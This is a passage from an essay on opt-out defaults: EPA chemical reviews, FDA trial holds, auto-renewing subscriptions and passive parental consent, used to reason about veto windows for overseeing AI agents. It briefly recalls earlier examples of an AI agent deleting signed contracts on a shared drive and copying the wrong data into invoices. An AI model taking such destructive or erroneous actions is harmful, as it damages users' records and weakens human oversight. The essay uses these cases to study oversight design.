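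Lack of information was a bigger problem than lack of time. The law required companies to hand over the test results they had, but it didn't require any particular tests, and few notices came with robust data. EPA's scientists often had to estimate a chemical's effects from its structure and from similar substances. EPA's *Day 90 Report* explains that the agency would have dropped a chemical from review if the only concern was that there was too little information to judge it. A company that had run no tests could therefore be better placed than one whose tests had found something worrying.

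### Several changes on one day

The Lautenberg Act, which took effect on 22 June 2016, reversed the default. EPA must now make a finding on every new chemical before it can go on the market. If EPA misses the deadline, it has to refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait for the finding.

The Act also changed what counts as a reason to object. EPA can now restrict a chemical solely because the agency lacks the information to assess it. EPA must consider the uses it can reasonably foresee, but previously it typically considered only known or intended uses. It must also consider people who are at greater risk than the general population because they are more exposed or more susceptible.

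The notices already under review give a rough idea of how much each change mattered. EPA started again on the 135 whose clocks it had not paused. By 19 September 2016 it had cleared 22 of them and provisionally decided to restrict 84. (Of the rest, 13 were incomplete or invalid, companies had withdrawn 8, and EPA was still studying 8.)

EPA reports its reasons for those 84 only in totals that include the 115 it had already flagged under the old law. Of these 199 chemicals, 144 might pose a risk in both their intended and their foreseen uses, 43 might do so only in foreseen uses, and EPA had too little information on the other 12. The 115 older cases are probably all among the 144, since EPA flagged them when it was mostly considering intended uses. If so, only 29 of the 84 new restrictions involved intended uses. The other 55, about two-thirds, were based on grounds that the new law had added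 or strengthened.

By this estimate, the new standard explains more of the extra restrictions than the new default does. The default may explain little even of the 29, because EPA had not finished reviewing those chemicals and might have objected to some of them under the old law. The orders also replaced some milder restrictions, since EPA would previously have dealt with many of the 43 by dropping the notice and writing a rule about new uses.

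### The same default with different results

EPA's decisions have varied widely since 2016, although the effect of its silence has not changed. The table covers standard notices and excludes the small share of chemicals that EPA kept off the market. The fiscal year starts in October.

| Fiscal year | Reviews completed | Allowed without restrictions | Allowed with restrictions | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
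| 2017 | 485 | 16% | 56% | 26% |
| 2018 | 262 | 16% | 58% | 26% |
| 2019 | 402 | 66% | 20% | 13% |
| 2020 | 319 | 55% | 29% | 15% |
| 2021 | 184 | 43% | 29% | 26% |
| 2022 | 147 | 23% | 56% | 20% |
| 2023 | 145 | 14% | 59% | 27% |
| 2024 | 216 | 19% | 61% | 16% |

After EPA changed its policy in mid-2018, the share of chemicals it allowed without restrictions rose from about one in six to two in three. Part of this increase may come from how EPA counts chemicals. In 2016, EPA expected to need orders for chemicals that were risky only in foreseen uses. It can also clear such a chemical and write a separate rule about new uses, and it then counts the chemical as unrestricted in its statistics.

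But relabelling is unlikely to explain most of the jump. In the 2016 batch, 43 of the 199 flagged chemicals, or 22%, raised concerns only about foreseen uses. If EPA had relabelled the same proportion of 2018's restricted chemicals as unrestricted, the share without restrictions would have risen from 16% to about 28%. The mix of chemicals may also have changed, though probably not enough to explain the rest. McLean, writing early in 2020, warned that EPA's recent approach might undercut some of the protection in the new law.

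By 2023 the unrestricted share had fallen to 14%. The tougher approach seems to have continued. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) counts only 13 findings in the first half of 2026 that a chemical or microorganism was unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk. In every other determination, EPA found that the substance might pose one.

Exemptions for chemicals made in small quantities, and a few similar exemptions, followed the same pattern. EPA denied none of the 309 applications it completed in 2019, but 119 of the 304 it completed in 2022. Requiring approval guarantees that someone makes a decision, but it doesn't determine how strict that person will be.

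### Long queues and fewer chemicals

Under the new duty, EPA had to make about five times as many determinations, and it has not kept up. It has 90 days to decide on a standard notice and can extend this to 180. According to the American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), 416 of the 453 chemicals under review on 28 May 2026 had passed 90 days, and 307 had been waiting for more than a year.

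Beveridge & Diamond, a law firm, puts the backlog at 571 submissions on 1 June 2026. That is close to the 564 that EPA had under review in April 2025, a total that included exemptions. EPA completed 135 cases in fiscal 2025, down from 165 the year before, according to Bergeson & Campbell, another law firm.

Companies are responsible for some of the waiting. In April 2025, 136 of the 427 standard cases were with the companies, which still had to provide information or sign an order. EPA also often gets an applicant's permission to take longer than 180 days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews*. A company may prefer a late decision to an early one that restricts its chemical.

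Far fewer new chemicals now reach the market. Companies must notify EPA when they begin making or importing a new chemical. The average number of these notices fell 73%, from 405 a year between 2010 and 2014 to 110 a year between 2021 and 2024.

The new default doesn't explain all of this fall. The number had already dropped to 267 in 2015, the year before the law changed. Companies have also been asking to introduce far fewer chemicals. About 65 chemicals reached the market for every 100 standard notices filed from 2010 to 2014, and 61 from 2021 to 2024. The chemicals that reached the market in each period aren't always the ones in that period's notices, because a company may start production years after filing, but the similar ratios suggest that most of the fall comes from companies not filing at all.

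The American Chemistry Council, which represents manufacturers, blames uncertainty about how long reviews will take. It says delays leave capital idle and push companies to develop chemicals in other countries. That is plausible, although EPA's figures don't match the council's timeline. The council says submissions fell sharply between 2016 and 2018 and have since risen modestly, whereas EPA recorded 753 notices and exemption applications in 2018, 483 in 2019 and 434 in 2024. The biggest drop came in the year when EPA was most lenient, so strict decisions can't fully explain the decline. Delays and fees may also have discouraged companies.

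Environmental groups, by contrast, have challenged EPA's approvals. Bergeson (2026), in *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*, reports that two groups went to a federal appeals court in August 2026 over chemicals used to make semiconductors. EPA rarely refuses a chemical outright. From June 2016 to April 2025, it kept 23 chemicals off the market, about 1% of completed reviews, and a court later struck down nine of those orders. However, companies withdrew another 21%, and some probably did so because they expected a refusal or costly restrictions.

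EPA struggles to restrict chemicals already in use, which strengthens the case for making companies wait. It finished its risk evaluation of 1-bromopropane in August 2020 and by law had two years to publish a final rule on the risks. It didn't propose one until 2024 and was planning to finish it in August 2026.

Neither side is complaining mainly about what the regulator's silence should mean. The American Chemistry Council supported the 2016 law and now says that the programme's structure, funding and accountability were not designed for its workload. The funding is also insecure. EPA's power to charge companies fees was due to expire on 30 September 2026, until Congress extended it in a stopgap spending law (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*).

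### Thirty days to object to a drug trial

Before a company or university can test a new drug on people, it must file an investigational new drug application with FDA. *The basics of preclinical drug development for neurodegenerative disease indications* lists the required contents, including the trial plan, details of how the drug is made, results of laboratory and animal studies, and any earlier experience in humans. If the applicant hears nothing within 30 days, the trial may begin.

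FDA's *SOPP 8201* (2026) sets out what happens in those 30 days at the agency's centre for biologics, which handles products such as vaccines and gene therapies. A project manager keeps the review on schedule, and each reviewer examines the part of the application in their field. A reviewer who finds a serious problem raises it at a team meeting with the head of their branch. FDA must normally try to resolve the problem with the applicant before ordering a hold. The centre aims to request any extra information by day 21, which leaves nine days for the applicant to reply and the team to read the answer.

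The project manager sends the team's recommendation, with reasons for holding the trial or letting it go ahead, to the director of the clinical division at least two business days before the deadline. The director makes the final decision. If the deadline falls on a weekend, the centre must notify the applicant of a hold by the Friday before. The procedure isn't evidence of how often staff follow it, but when they do, FDA's silence means that a team has read the application and decided not to object.

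FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives examples of what can lead to a hold. The drug may contain impurities that the applicant hasn't identified well enough to assess, or the animal studies may not support the planned dose. The applicant may also plan to dose all participants at once, instead of waiting to see how the first ones respond, even though the drug could cause an unpredictable acute reaction.

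In fiscal 2013 the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 initial applications and put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold within the 30 days. The most common reason was problems with the drug's chemistry or manufacturing, followed by the clinical plan and then toxicology. More than half of the trials on hold got permission to proceed within a year. The rates were similar for companies and researchers, and for rare and common diseases.

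More recent hold rates for biologics start higher but fall steeply. RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024) gives rates of 26% in fiscal 2021, 22% in 2022, 13% in 2023 and 8.4% by the third quarter of 2024. According to Outsourced Pharma (2024), FDA put 126 of 585 applications (about 22%) for new cell and gene therapies from 2021 to 2023 on hold within 30 days. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* reports that about a quarter of applications for herbal and other botanical drugs filed through 2020 ended their first review on hold or withdrawn.

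The hold rate doesn't show how often reviewers catch trials that should be stopped, because nobody knows how many such trials went ahead. So the fall in biologics holds could be good or bad news. Christopher Joneckis, an official at the biologics centre, attributed the fall to earlier meetings with applicants, better staff training and new procedures for ordering holds. If applicants fix problems before they file, fewer holds are necessary. But reviewers may also have become more reluctant to object.

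In March 2023 two members of Congress pressed the centre not to use holds to gain more time for review, in a letter published by Rep. Guthrie's office (2023). Such a hold would resemble the protective denials that some Dutch permit offices issued. The letter doesn't say how often this happened, and the hold rate had begun to fall before it was sent. The Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* reports that holds on other drugs rose to a 12-year high in 2023. The 2013 rate may therefore understate how often the drug centre objects today.

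### Why FDA's window gets a real review

FDA's window has the same default as EPA's old one, but it resembles the new chemical law in what the reviewer can do about missing information:

| | Chemicals before 2016 | Chemicals since 2016 | New drug trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the agency doesn't respond | Production may start | Production must wait | The trial may start |
| Safety tests required in advance | None in particular | None in particular | Enough to assess the risk to participants |
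| Missing information | Usually a reason to drop the review | A reason to restrict the chemical | A reason to hold the trial |

This difference probably matters a lot. Under the old chemical law, EPA needed some evidence of risk before it could object, and the company had little reason to produce any. An FDA reviewer can object because the application doesn't contain enough information to judge the danger. The applicant then has to supply that information and has a strong reason to do so quickly. The same rule would have helped in Hossain and colleagues' invoice example. If the reviewer could refuse a request because it didn't show where a file's contents came from, they wouldn't need to work out that the AI agent had copied the wrong data.

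The number of qualified people available to read filings matters more than the number of filings. EPA received 1,044 submissions in fiscal 2013, including exemption applications, fewer than the 1,410 that reached FDA's drug centre. FDA seems to invest heavily in reviewers. The letter from Congress mentions plans to hire 125 more people to help review cell and gene therapies, a field that produced about 195 new trial applications a year. Those employees have other work too, so these figures don't measure staff per application, but they suggest why a 30-day deadline can be realistic.

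FDA can also correct a mistake more easily than EPA can. It can put a trial on hold after it has begun, which stops recruitment and normally means taking existing participants off the drug, or it can hold just one part and let the rest continue. Letting a trial start therefore isn't a final decision, and the people at risk are a known group whose doctors are watching for side effects. A chemical, by contrast, may be in thousands of products by the time EPA becomes concerned about it.

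Some of the work also happens before the 30 days start. Applicants for some biologics can meet FDA before they file, and a pilot that FDA proposed in June 2026 would take this further. As Ropes & Gray (2026) describe it, FDA could see recommendations on finished parts of an application before the rest was ready, and the 30 days would start only once the application was complete. Thirty days is evidently still too slow for some applicants. FDA wants to speed up early trials because some companies have moved them to countries such as China and Australia, according to Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026).

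The two agencies' records suggest that a duty to review, with enough staff to carry it out, matters more than the default. FDA does a real review even though its rule lets trials start if it doesn't respond. EPA's rule doesn't let chemicals through without a response, yet its results under that rule swung from lenient to strict, and hundreds of applications are waiting because it has too few staff to review them. The comparison is limited because the agencies differ in many ways, and drug trials are easier to supervise than chemicals. Still, it fits the formula from the shared-drive example, in which the default matters less as the response rate gets closer to 100%.

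The default matters a lot for EPA. If the old one still applied and companies stopped agreeing to delays, many of the 416 overdue chemicals could go on sale without a finding. When the agency is slow, the approval gate holds up companies' sales, whereas the veto window would put the people exposed to the chemicals at risk.

FDA also requires explicit permission in some cases. Emergency studies that enrol patients too ill to consent can't start without the agency's written authorisation. A trial that FDA has put on hold stays on hold until the agency says it can proceed, even if the agency misses its target of answering within 30 days of receiving a complete response to its objections.

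## Subscriptions that renew unless the customer cancels

Permit offices and drug regulators employ people to review applications and raise objections, but the only reviewer of a subscription renewal is the customer, who has other things to do. The seller also earns money when the customer doesn't object. American regulators call this kind of sale a negative option, meaning that the seller treats the customer's silence as agreement to be charged.

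### From a free trial to a monthly charge

Suppose a streaming service offers a free month and then charges $15 a month. The terms on the sign-up page are the notice, the free month is the veto window, and the customer objects by cancelling. By default, the service charges them $15 when the free month ends. A customer who misses that deadline can still cancel before the next monthly charge, so each missed deadline costs only $15, but cancelling doesn't usually get them a refund for past charges.

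An AI agent announces its plan seconds or minutes before it acts, whereas a customer starting a free trial of a film service reads the terms a month before the charge, while thinking about the films. Unless the seller sends a reminder, the customer gets no notice when the deadline arrives.

*Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026), a request for public comment from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), lists three other forms of negative option. Some contracts renew when their fixed term ends, and some deliveries continue until the customer cancels. In a "prenotification plan", such as a product-of-the-month club, the seller announces each selection and ships it unless the member declines. This form is the closest to an agent's veto window because a new notice comes before each action. A 1973 rule gives members at least ten days to decline, and a seller who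 allows less time must credit them for anything they return and pay the postage. The rule covers only prenotification plans, and in 2024 FTC staff estimated that only 25 sellers were subject to it.

### What happens when a card expires

A customer who keeps paying for a subscription may like the service or may have forgotten about it, and the payments look the same either way. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used card replacements to tell these customers apart. When a bank replaces a payment card, the customer typically has to give the seller the new card's details to keep the subscription. That month, a customer who does nothing loses the service instead of renewing it.

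The study used data from a large American card network on ten popular services, including entertainment, home security and newspapers. The final sample covered 635,021 subscriptions paid with cards that were replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up. In an ordinary month, a service lost about 2 of every 100 original subscribers. In the two months around a card replacement, it lost about 8 a month.

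Some of those customers might have moved the subscription to a different card. But spending on groceries and petrol returned to its earlier level once the new card arrived, so people hadn't generally stopped using the account.

To work out how many customers had been paying without noticing, Einav and colleagues built a simple model. Let v be what the service is worth to a customer in a given month, minus its price. It drifts over time according to

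vₜ = ρvₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where ρ sets how much of last month's value carries over and ε is a random change. A customer who is paying attention cancels as soon as v falls below zero, and one who isn't keeps paying. In an ordinary month the chance of paying attention is λ, and just after a card replacement it is 1.

If λ were always 1, dissatisfied customers would already have left, and a new card would not affect cancellations. A big jump in cancellations implies that many people were paying for something they no longer wanted, so λ is low. The researchers chose the values that best matched each service's record of cancellations.

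λ averaged 0.18. This is in effect a monthly response rate, far below the 60% assumed in the shared-drive example, and it means a customer decides whether to keep the service about once every five or six months.

Einav and colleagues then simulated ten years of payments and compared them with what fully attentive customers would have paid. Inattention raised sellers' revenue by 87% on average, but the increase varied widely between services. The table shows the services with the smallest and largest increases, and the one whose customers were least attentive.

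| Service | Chance of paying attention in a month | Average months subscribed | Months if always attentive | Extra revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 50% | 23.8 | 20.4 | 14% |
| B | 18% | 14.2 | 3.9 | 230% |
| I | 4.5% | 54.7 | 3.9 | 116% |

(The months leave out customers who would never have cancelled. About a quarter of service I's customers were in that group, which is why its extra revenue is lower than service B's.)

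The same jump could come from people who know about the subscription but find cancelling too much trouble. Under that explanation, some of the people who leave when their card expires mildly like the service but don't want the trouble of entering a new card number. A model based on hassle fitted the data nearly as well and put the extra revenue at 120% on average. Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably the bigger cause, but they describe the evidence as circumstantial.

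### Readers who stayed away

These estimates cover only people who signed up, so they leave out anyone who refused a free trial because they expected to forget to cancel it.

*Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026) measured that group with a field experiment at a large European newspaper. From May to August 2018, the newspaper showed trial offers to 1.39 million readers who had reached its paywall. Some offers renewed automatically into a paid subscription, and others ended unless the reader renewed. The trials lasted two or four weeks and were free or cost €0.99. After the trial, the price was the same for everyone, at €19.99 a month for two months and then €34.99. In the groups compared, both kinds of offer required payment details, so reluctance to give a card number can't explain the difference.

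Automatic renewal reduced the number of readers who took any subscription during the trial period by 35%. For several months afterwards, readers offered automatic renewal still spent more days subscribed, because those who had signed up were slow to leave, but this difference disappeared by about the end of the first year. Over the whole experiment, including the 20 months after the trial, automatic renewal reduced the number of readers who ever subscribed by 23%. Fewer than one reader in 200 ever subscribed, so these large percentage changes represent a small share of all readers.

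Readers who took the automatically renewing trial behaved much like the American card users. Miller and colleagues estimate that someone who no longer wanted the subscription had an 85% chance each month of failing to cancel it. More than half of those who stayed on after the trial didn't visit the website during the two weeks the researchers could track them.

The cost of this adds up quickly. Suppose a reader takes the trial, wants to leave when it ends, and has an 85% chance of failing to cancel each month. Their expected bill after the trial is

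0.85 × €19.99 + 0.85² × €19.99 + 0.85³ × €34.99 + 0.85⁴ × €34.99 + …,

which comes to about €175. A reader who knows this about themselves has a good reason to turn down a free newspaper.

Many readers apparently did know that they might not cancel on time, because otherwise the renewal clause should have made little difference to how many took the trial. Miller and colleagues estimate that about 46% of the potential customers in their model were prone to inertia, and that 92% of those foresaw it. The 92% figure is less certain than the drop in sign-ups, because the model treats people as either fully aware of their inertia or completely unaware of it. Some readers may also dislike companies that renew automatically. The researchers found signs of this but estimate that the effect was small. In an earlier draft, Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2023) reported smaller reductions, of 24% in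 subscriptions and 10% in subscribers, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Readers who foresaw that they might not get around to cancelling stayed away from the newspaper's automatically renewing trial. Those who didn't foresee this, and so were likely to pay by mistake, were up to five times as common among the people who took the trial as in the population the researchers modelled.

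Miller and colleagues conclude that readers' awareness limited how far the newspaper could exploit them. That seems right, but the newspaper didn't clearly lose money. Its total revenue per reader stayed about 2.5 cents higher with automatic renewal, compared with an average of 29 cents across the experiment. By month 16, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The gain is far smaller than the 87% from the card data, as expected when people can refuse the offer in the first place.

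Among people who took the trial, the conversion rate to a paid subscription was 1,200% higher with automatic renewal. That figure leaves out the readers the offer put off, so a manager could easily have missed them.

### When the seller designs the notice

The newspaper also made it easier to respond when a reader's silence would cost it money. If a trial was due to end automatically, the newspaper emailed the reader a one-click renewal link about five days beforehand, then sent several more emails if the reader did nothing. To cancel an automatically renewing subscription, a reader had to phone the call centre, use a contact page, or send a letter or an email.

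This conflict of interest makes subscriptions a harsher case than most of the others. In the shared-drive example, nobody gains when the agent deletes the signed contracts. When a customer pays for a month they didn't want, their loss is the seller's income. The seller also writes the notice, chooses the deadline and decides how the customer can object, so it can weaken each link in the chain that a successful veto needs. (A company that charges for an AI agent by usage has a milder form of the same conflict, because it earns less when users stop the agent.)

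*Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a January 2026 complaint in which the FTC alleged that JustAnswer, an online question-and-answer service, advertised access for $1 to $5 while charging monthly fees of up to $125. According to the complaint, the fee appeared in smaller type than the surrounding text, between the card number boxes and the confirmation button.

Some sellers have enrolled customers without asking for their card numbers. A Senate investigation that began in 2009 found that three companies had signed people up for membership clubs through offers shown just after they bought something on another website. Having to enter their card details again might have alerted customers to the charge, but the retailer passed the details on to the club. The practice brought in more than $1 billion, and customers asked their banks to reverse 1.4 million charges between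 2006 and 2008.

A longer window can also work in the seller's favour. In the theoretical model in *Trial Length, Pricing, and Rationally Inattentive Customers* (2025), customers find a distant deadline harder to keep track of, which gives the seller a reason to lengthen the trial. But customers who realise this are less willing to sign up, so the seller also has a reason to shorten it. In the newspaper experiment, sign-ups were about 5% higher with a four-week trial than with a two-week one, a difference that could be due to chance. Similarly, a longer veto window gives an alert reviewer more time to check an AI agent's action, but a busy reviewer also has more time to forget about it.

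### Reminders and easier cancellation

Making cancellation easier helps people who have decided to leave, while a reminder helps people who have forgotten they are paying. Miller and colleagues estimate that the hassle of cancelling was equivalent to only about 22 cents, which suggests that a simpler process alone wouldn't have done much for the newspaper's readers. The estimate is surprisingly low for a process that could involve a phone call. If people put off the call for months, their reluctance may appear in the model as inaction, so 22 cents probably understates the hassle.

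Neither the card study nor the newspaper experiment measured the effect of reminders on cancellation. The closest estimate comes from Einav and colleagues, who simulated a rule that ended a subscription every six months unless the customer actively renewed it. The rule removed 45% of the extra revenue from inattention. The figure was 48% in the model based on hassle.

A reminder every six months would probably have less effect, because some customers wouldn't read it and their subscriptions would still renew. The 45% is therefore best treated as an upper limit. More frequent reminders could still save people a lot of money. Someone who wants to leave but has an 85% chance of failing to cancel each month makes 5.7 unwanted payments on average. If a monthly reminder cut that chance to 70%, the average would fall to 2.3.

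Card networks already require some reminders. According to Rijo, since April 2020 Visa has required sellers to send customers a way to cancel at least seven days before the first charge after a free trial. Mastercard's rule is three to seven days. The newspaper experiment and much of the period covered by the card data came before Visa's rule, so customers may now catch more unwanted trials than those studies suggest. Eser notes in *Regulating Inertia* that laws on automatic renewal often require reminders for yearly subscriptions but not for shorter contracts. Such laws may not cover monthly subscriptions like the ones in both studies.

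The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 is more demanding. Sellers must remind customers before a trial turns into a full-price subscription, and generally at least every six months after that. Customers also get 14 days to cancel when they first sign up, and another 14 when a trial converts or a contract renews for a year or more. The later cooling-off period lets people who missed the deadline undo the result, like the extra six weeks in which Dutch neighbours could object to a silent permit. The government planned to start these rules in spring 2026, then postponed them until autumn 2026 at the earliest.

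### The American rule that never took effect

Since 2010, American law has required online sellers to disclose the terms before taking a customer's payment details, get the customer's express informed consent, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. In October 2024 the FTC adopted a broader "click-to-cancel" rule that covered every kind of negative option, sold online, by phone or in person. Sellers would have had to get separate consent to the automatic charges, show the important terms right beside where the customer agreed, and make cancelling at least as easy as signing up. The rule also banned misrepresentations. Its main requirements didn't include reminders, so it would have done little for customers who forgot about their subscriptions.

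Industry groups challenged the rule, and a federal appeals court struck it down on 8 July 2025, six days before sellers had to comply. The court objected to how the FTC had made the rule and didn't decide whether the rule was a good idea. When a rule's effect on the economy will reach $100 million, the FTC must publish a preliminary analysis of its costs, benefits and alternatives. The FTC had estimated a smaller effect. According to Manatt's *Eighth Circuit Vacates the FTC’s Recently Amended Negative Option Rule*, one of the agency's own administrative law judges found in early 2024 that the effect would exceed $100 million and called the cost estimate "clearly unrealistically low", but the FTC went ahead without the analysis.

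The older laws can still be expensive for sellers who break them. The FTC sued Amazon in 2023, alleging that it enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. On 17 September 2025 a judge ruled against Amazon on some of the claims, and eight days later the company settled for $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for customer refunds. In October 2026 the FTC and two states sued a contact lens retailer, partly for failing to explain adequately how to cancel its automatic refills, according to the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)*, a law firm's newsletter.

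The FTC also began a new attempt to write a general rule in January 2026, according to *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026) by Gibson Dunn, the law firm that represented the industry groups in court. The FTC took public comments until 13 April, after which it could propose a rule, suggest narrower amendments or drop the matter (Covington, *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule*, 2026). In the meantime, the court's decision has put the 1973 rule back in force. Some places have their own rules. New York City's click-to-cancel rule was due to take effect on 1 October 2026 (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*, 2026).

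Complaints to the FTC about negative options rose from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025. Some of that increase may reflect the growing number of subscriptions.

### Customers who want continuity

Sellers argue that automatic renewal serves customers who would be annoyed or harmed if a service stopped. Christopher Mufarrige, the FTC's head of consumer protection, accepts part of this argument. Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Comment on Potential Updates to Negative Option Rule* (2026) quotes him as saying that such subscriptions can lower transaction costs and ensure "uninterrupted service". Einav and colleagues also acknowledge the convenience and doubt that customers should have to renew every month.

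The strength of the argument depends on the service. In the formula from the shared-drive example, let H be the cost of an unwanted month and B the harm to a customer of losing a service they wanted. For the newspaper, H is €34.99 and B is little more than the effort of one click, because a reader can renew the next time they reach the paywall. If we value that effort at 50 cents, automatic renewal is better for readers only when fewer than about 1.4% of renewals are unwanted. The share was probably much higher, because many of the readers who stayed on after the trial weren't opening the website.

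Suppose a home alarm subscription costs $30 a month, and an unnoticed lapse costs a customer $300 on average because of the risk of a burglary. Automatic renewal is then better unless more than 91% of renewals are unwanted.

Einav and colleagues suggest a compromise for digital services: the seller would need the customer to actively renew only after the account had been dormant for some time. People who read an online newspaper every day would never have to do anything, while those who had forgotten their subscription would stop paying. Sellers already have the information to do this. But the test wouldn't work for a home alarm, because a customer can go years without touching it and still want it on.

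## Parents and class members who count as consenting if they do not refuse

A parent's silence is as hard to interpret as a subscriber's. Suppose a school writes to parents about a research survey on alcohol and asks them to reply by Friday if they don't want their child to take part. Most don't reply. Some have read the letter and are happy with the idea. Some never saw the letter because their child left it in a school bag. Others dislike the idea but don't object, because they would have to ring the school during working hours or don't want their child to be the only one sent to the library.

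The school will treat all the parents who said nothing as having agreed. To find out how many really did, someone has to ask them, and a few researchers have done that.

### What happens when parents have to sign

Passive consent is a form of veto window, because a child takes part unless a parent refuses. Active consent requires a parent to say yes, usually by signing a form. Far more children take part under passive consent. Villarreal, Castro-Villarreal and Peterson pooled 38 American studies of mental health screening in schools and found that 90% of eligible students took part in the first screening under passive consent, compared with 55% under active consent. An earlier meta-analysis of 11 studies, summarised in *The Change From Passive to Active Parental Consent on Sample Composition* (Koning and van der Rijst, 2026), found ranges of 90–100% under passive consent and 30–60% under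 active consent.

The children left out when a study requires a parent's signature aren't a random selection. *The Effects of Requiring Parental Consent for Research on Adolescents' Risk Behaviors* (Liu, Cox and colleagues, 2017) combined 15 studies covering 104,074 children. Studies that required signatures had younger children, more girls and fewer African Americans than passive-consent studies, which included children unless a parent refused. Students in the passive-consent studies reported more substance use, so a survey that requires signatures may underestimate how much teenagers drink and smoke.

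Dent, Galaif and colleagues (1993), in *Demographic, Psychosocial and Behavioral Differences*, looked at the families who didn't respond. Their children took more risks, and were less likely to live with both parents and more likely to be home alone after school. This is a problem for a veto window too, because if a survey could upset a child who is already struggling, that child's parents may be among the least likely to read the letter and object.

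The pattern varies from place to place, though. Koning and van der Rijst followed 691 Dutch students in a study that began with passive consent and then switched one of its two schools to active consent. Only 50.9% had consent for the next round. The students who dropped out drank more, but they were also more often girls and more often in the higher school tracks, and Koning and van der Rijst concluded that they were not particularly an at-risk group. (Students of 16 and over could decide for themselves, so some of the missing consent was their own choice.)

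### Going back to the silent parents

Ellickson and Hawes (1989), in *An Assessment of Active Versus Passive Methods for Obtaining Parental Consent*, examined what parents' silence meant under active and passive consent. They sent consent packages by first-class post to the parents of students at two junior high schools. Almost all the parents received them, but getting parents to pay attention often took further contact.

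Under passive consent, parents who didn't reply had typically made a conscious decision to let their child take part. Under active consent, most parents who didn't return the form were also willing but hadn't said so, which Ellickson and Hawes called latent consent. Vigorous chasing brought in many more forms but took a lot of time and money. *Parents’ perceptions of parental consent procedures for social science research* (van Woudenberg, Rozendaal and Buijzen, 2023) reports that Ellickson and Hawes found an unreturned form about ten times as likely to reflect latent consent as latent refusal, and that they estimated the cost of active consent at $15 per participant (about $28 in 2022 money).

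At ten to one, treating silence as a refusal leaves out ten willing children for every child it correctly keeps out. But by the formula from the shared-drive example, passive consent has the lower expected loss only if including a child against a parent's wishes is less than ten times as bad as leaving out a willing one. An anonymous questionnaire about school lunches probably meets that condition, and a study that takes blood samples probably doesn't.

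Parents seem to draw a similar line. Van Woudenberg and colleagues asked 156 Dutch parents to rate passive and active consent from 1 (not appropriate at all) to 7 (very appropriate) for ten kinds of research. For studies that only observe a class, passive consent scored 5.1 and active consent 4.7, a difference that could be due to chance. For clinical studies, the scores were 2.7 and 5.5. Parents also liked a mixture, in which they would sign once at the start of the school year for a series of studies and could then opt out of any of them. The signature has the practical advantage of showing that the school can reach the parent.

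The ten-to-one ratio comes from two schools whose parents got far more than a single letter, and it may not hold elsewhere. Ellickson and Hawes recommended passive consent only with backup measures and privacy safeguards. *Challenges to obtaining parental permission for child participation* describes a smoking-prevention programme in 40 schools in Doha, where students carried the forms home and were supposed to bring them back the next day. Between 48% and 63% of parents returned the form, depending on the group of schools, but only 16% to 25% accepted. Most of the parents who answered refused, so assuming that the silent ones consented would have been rash.

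### Parents who don't remember the form

Matthew Courser, a researcher at the Pacific Institute for Research and Evaluation, ran a survey on risky behaviour in 14 Kentucky school districts, half with active consent and half with passive. Students took the consent forms home about three weeks before the survey. *Active or passive* (2010), an article based partly on an interview with Courser, gives average response rates of 29% under active consent and 79% under passive.

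Courser then asked parents whether they remembered the form. Very few did in either group, and parents overstated how often they had returned it, apparently because they thought a good parent would have. Courser had hoped to persuade ethics boards to relax about passive consent, but came to believe that it "isn't consent at all". The American office that oversees research on people has likewise told researchers that passive consent doesn't meet the rules on parental permission, so they need a parent's active agreement or a waiver from their ethics board.

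Courser's result may differ from Ellickson and Hawes's partly because the forms reached parents differently. Ellickson and Hawes mailed theirs and followed up, whereas the Kentucky forms went home in school bags. Memory is also a poor test of whether someone read a form. If fewer than 29% of parents in Kentucky's active-consent districts remembered a form, some must have forgotten forms they had signed.

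A parent who ignores the form may still know about the study. Relias Media's *Most Parents Decide on Study Participation Before Receiving Consent Form* reports a survey of 88 parents who had enrolled their children in a weight-management study or declined to. Two-thirds had decided before the form arrived, and only a quarter of those who remembered receiving it said they had learned anything new from it. But those parents had heard about the study some other way. A parent whose only source is a letter in a school bag won't know about the study if they don't read the letter.

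People can overlook an instruction even in a question they are answering. Van Woudenberg and colleagues told the parents in their survey, who earned points for taking part, to select "totally disagree" on one item. Of the 204 eligible parents, 48 chose a different answer.

Where the notice appears may matter as much as the default. In the same article, Steven Pokorny, who worked on a study of teenage tobacco use, described adding a consent statement to a form that parents already had to sign for the student handbook and internet use. More than 90% of parents returned it. This was active consent with a response rate comparable to that of passive consent, although parents signing several things at once may not read any of them closely.

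A low refusal rate may not mean that people agree. In *Variability in IRBs regarding parental acceptance of passive consent*, Higgerson, Olsho and colleagues (2014) identified 4,529 potential participants for medical research at 22 centres. Where the ethics board accepted passive consent, researchers could approach a family unless the parents opted out, and only 1.6% did. When the researchers then asked parents to enrol, 38.1% refused.

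These parents' silence had allowed only an approach, and it is reasonable to accept a conversation and then turn down the study. But anyone who had taken the 98.4% silence rate as support for the study itself would have been badly wrong. At the centres that required active consent, 11.8% refused before the approach and 12.2% when asked to enrol. If the enrolment refusal rates cover only parents who hadn't already refused, about 39% refused in total under passive consent and 23% under active consent. The families at the two sets of centres probably differed in other ways, so the consent rule may not explain that gap.

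### Class members who stay in

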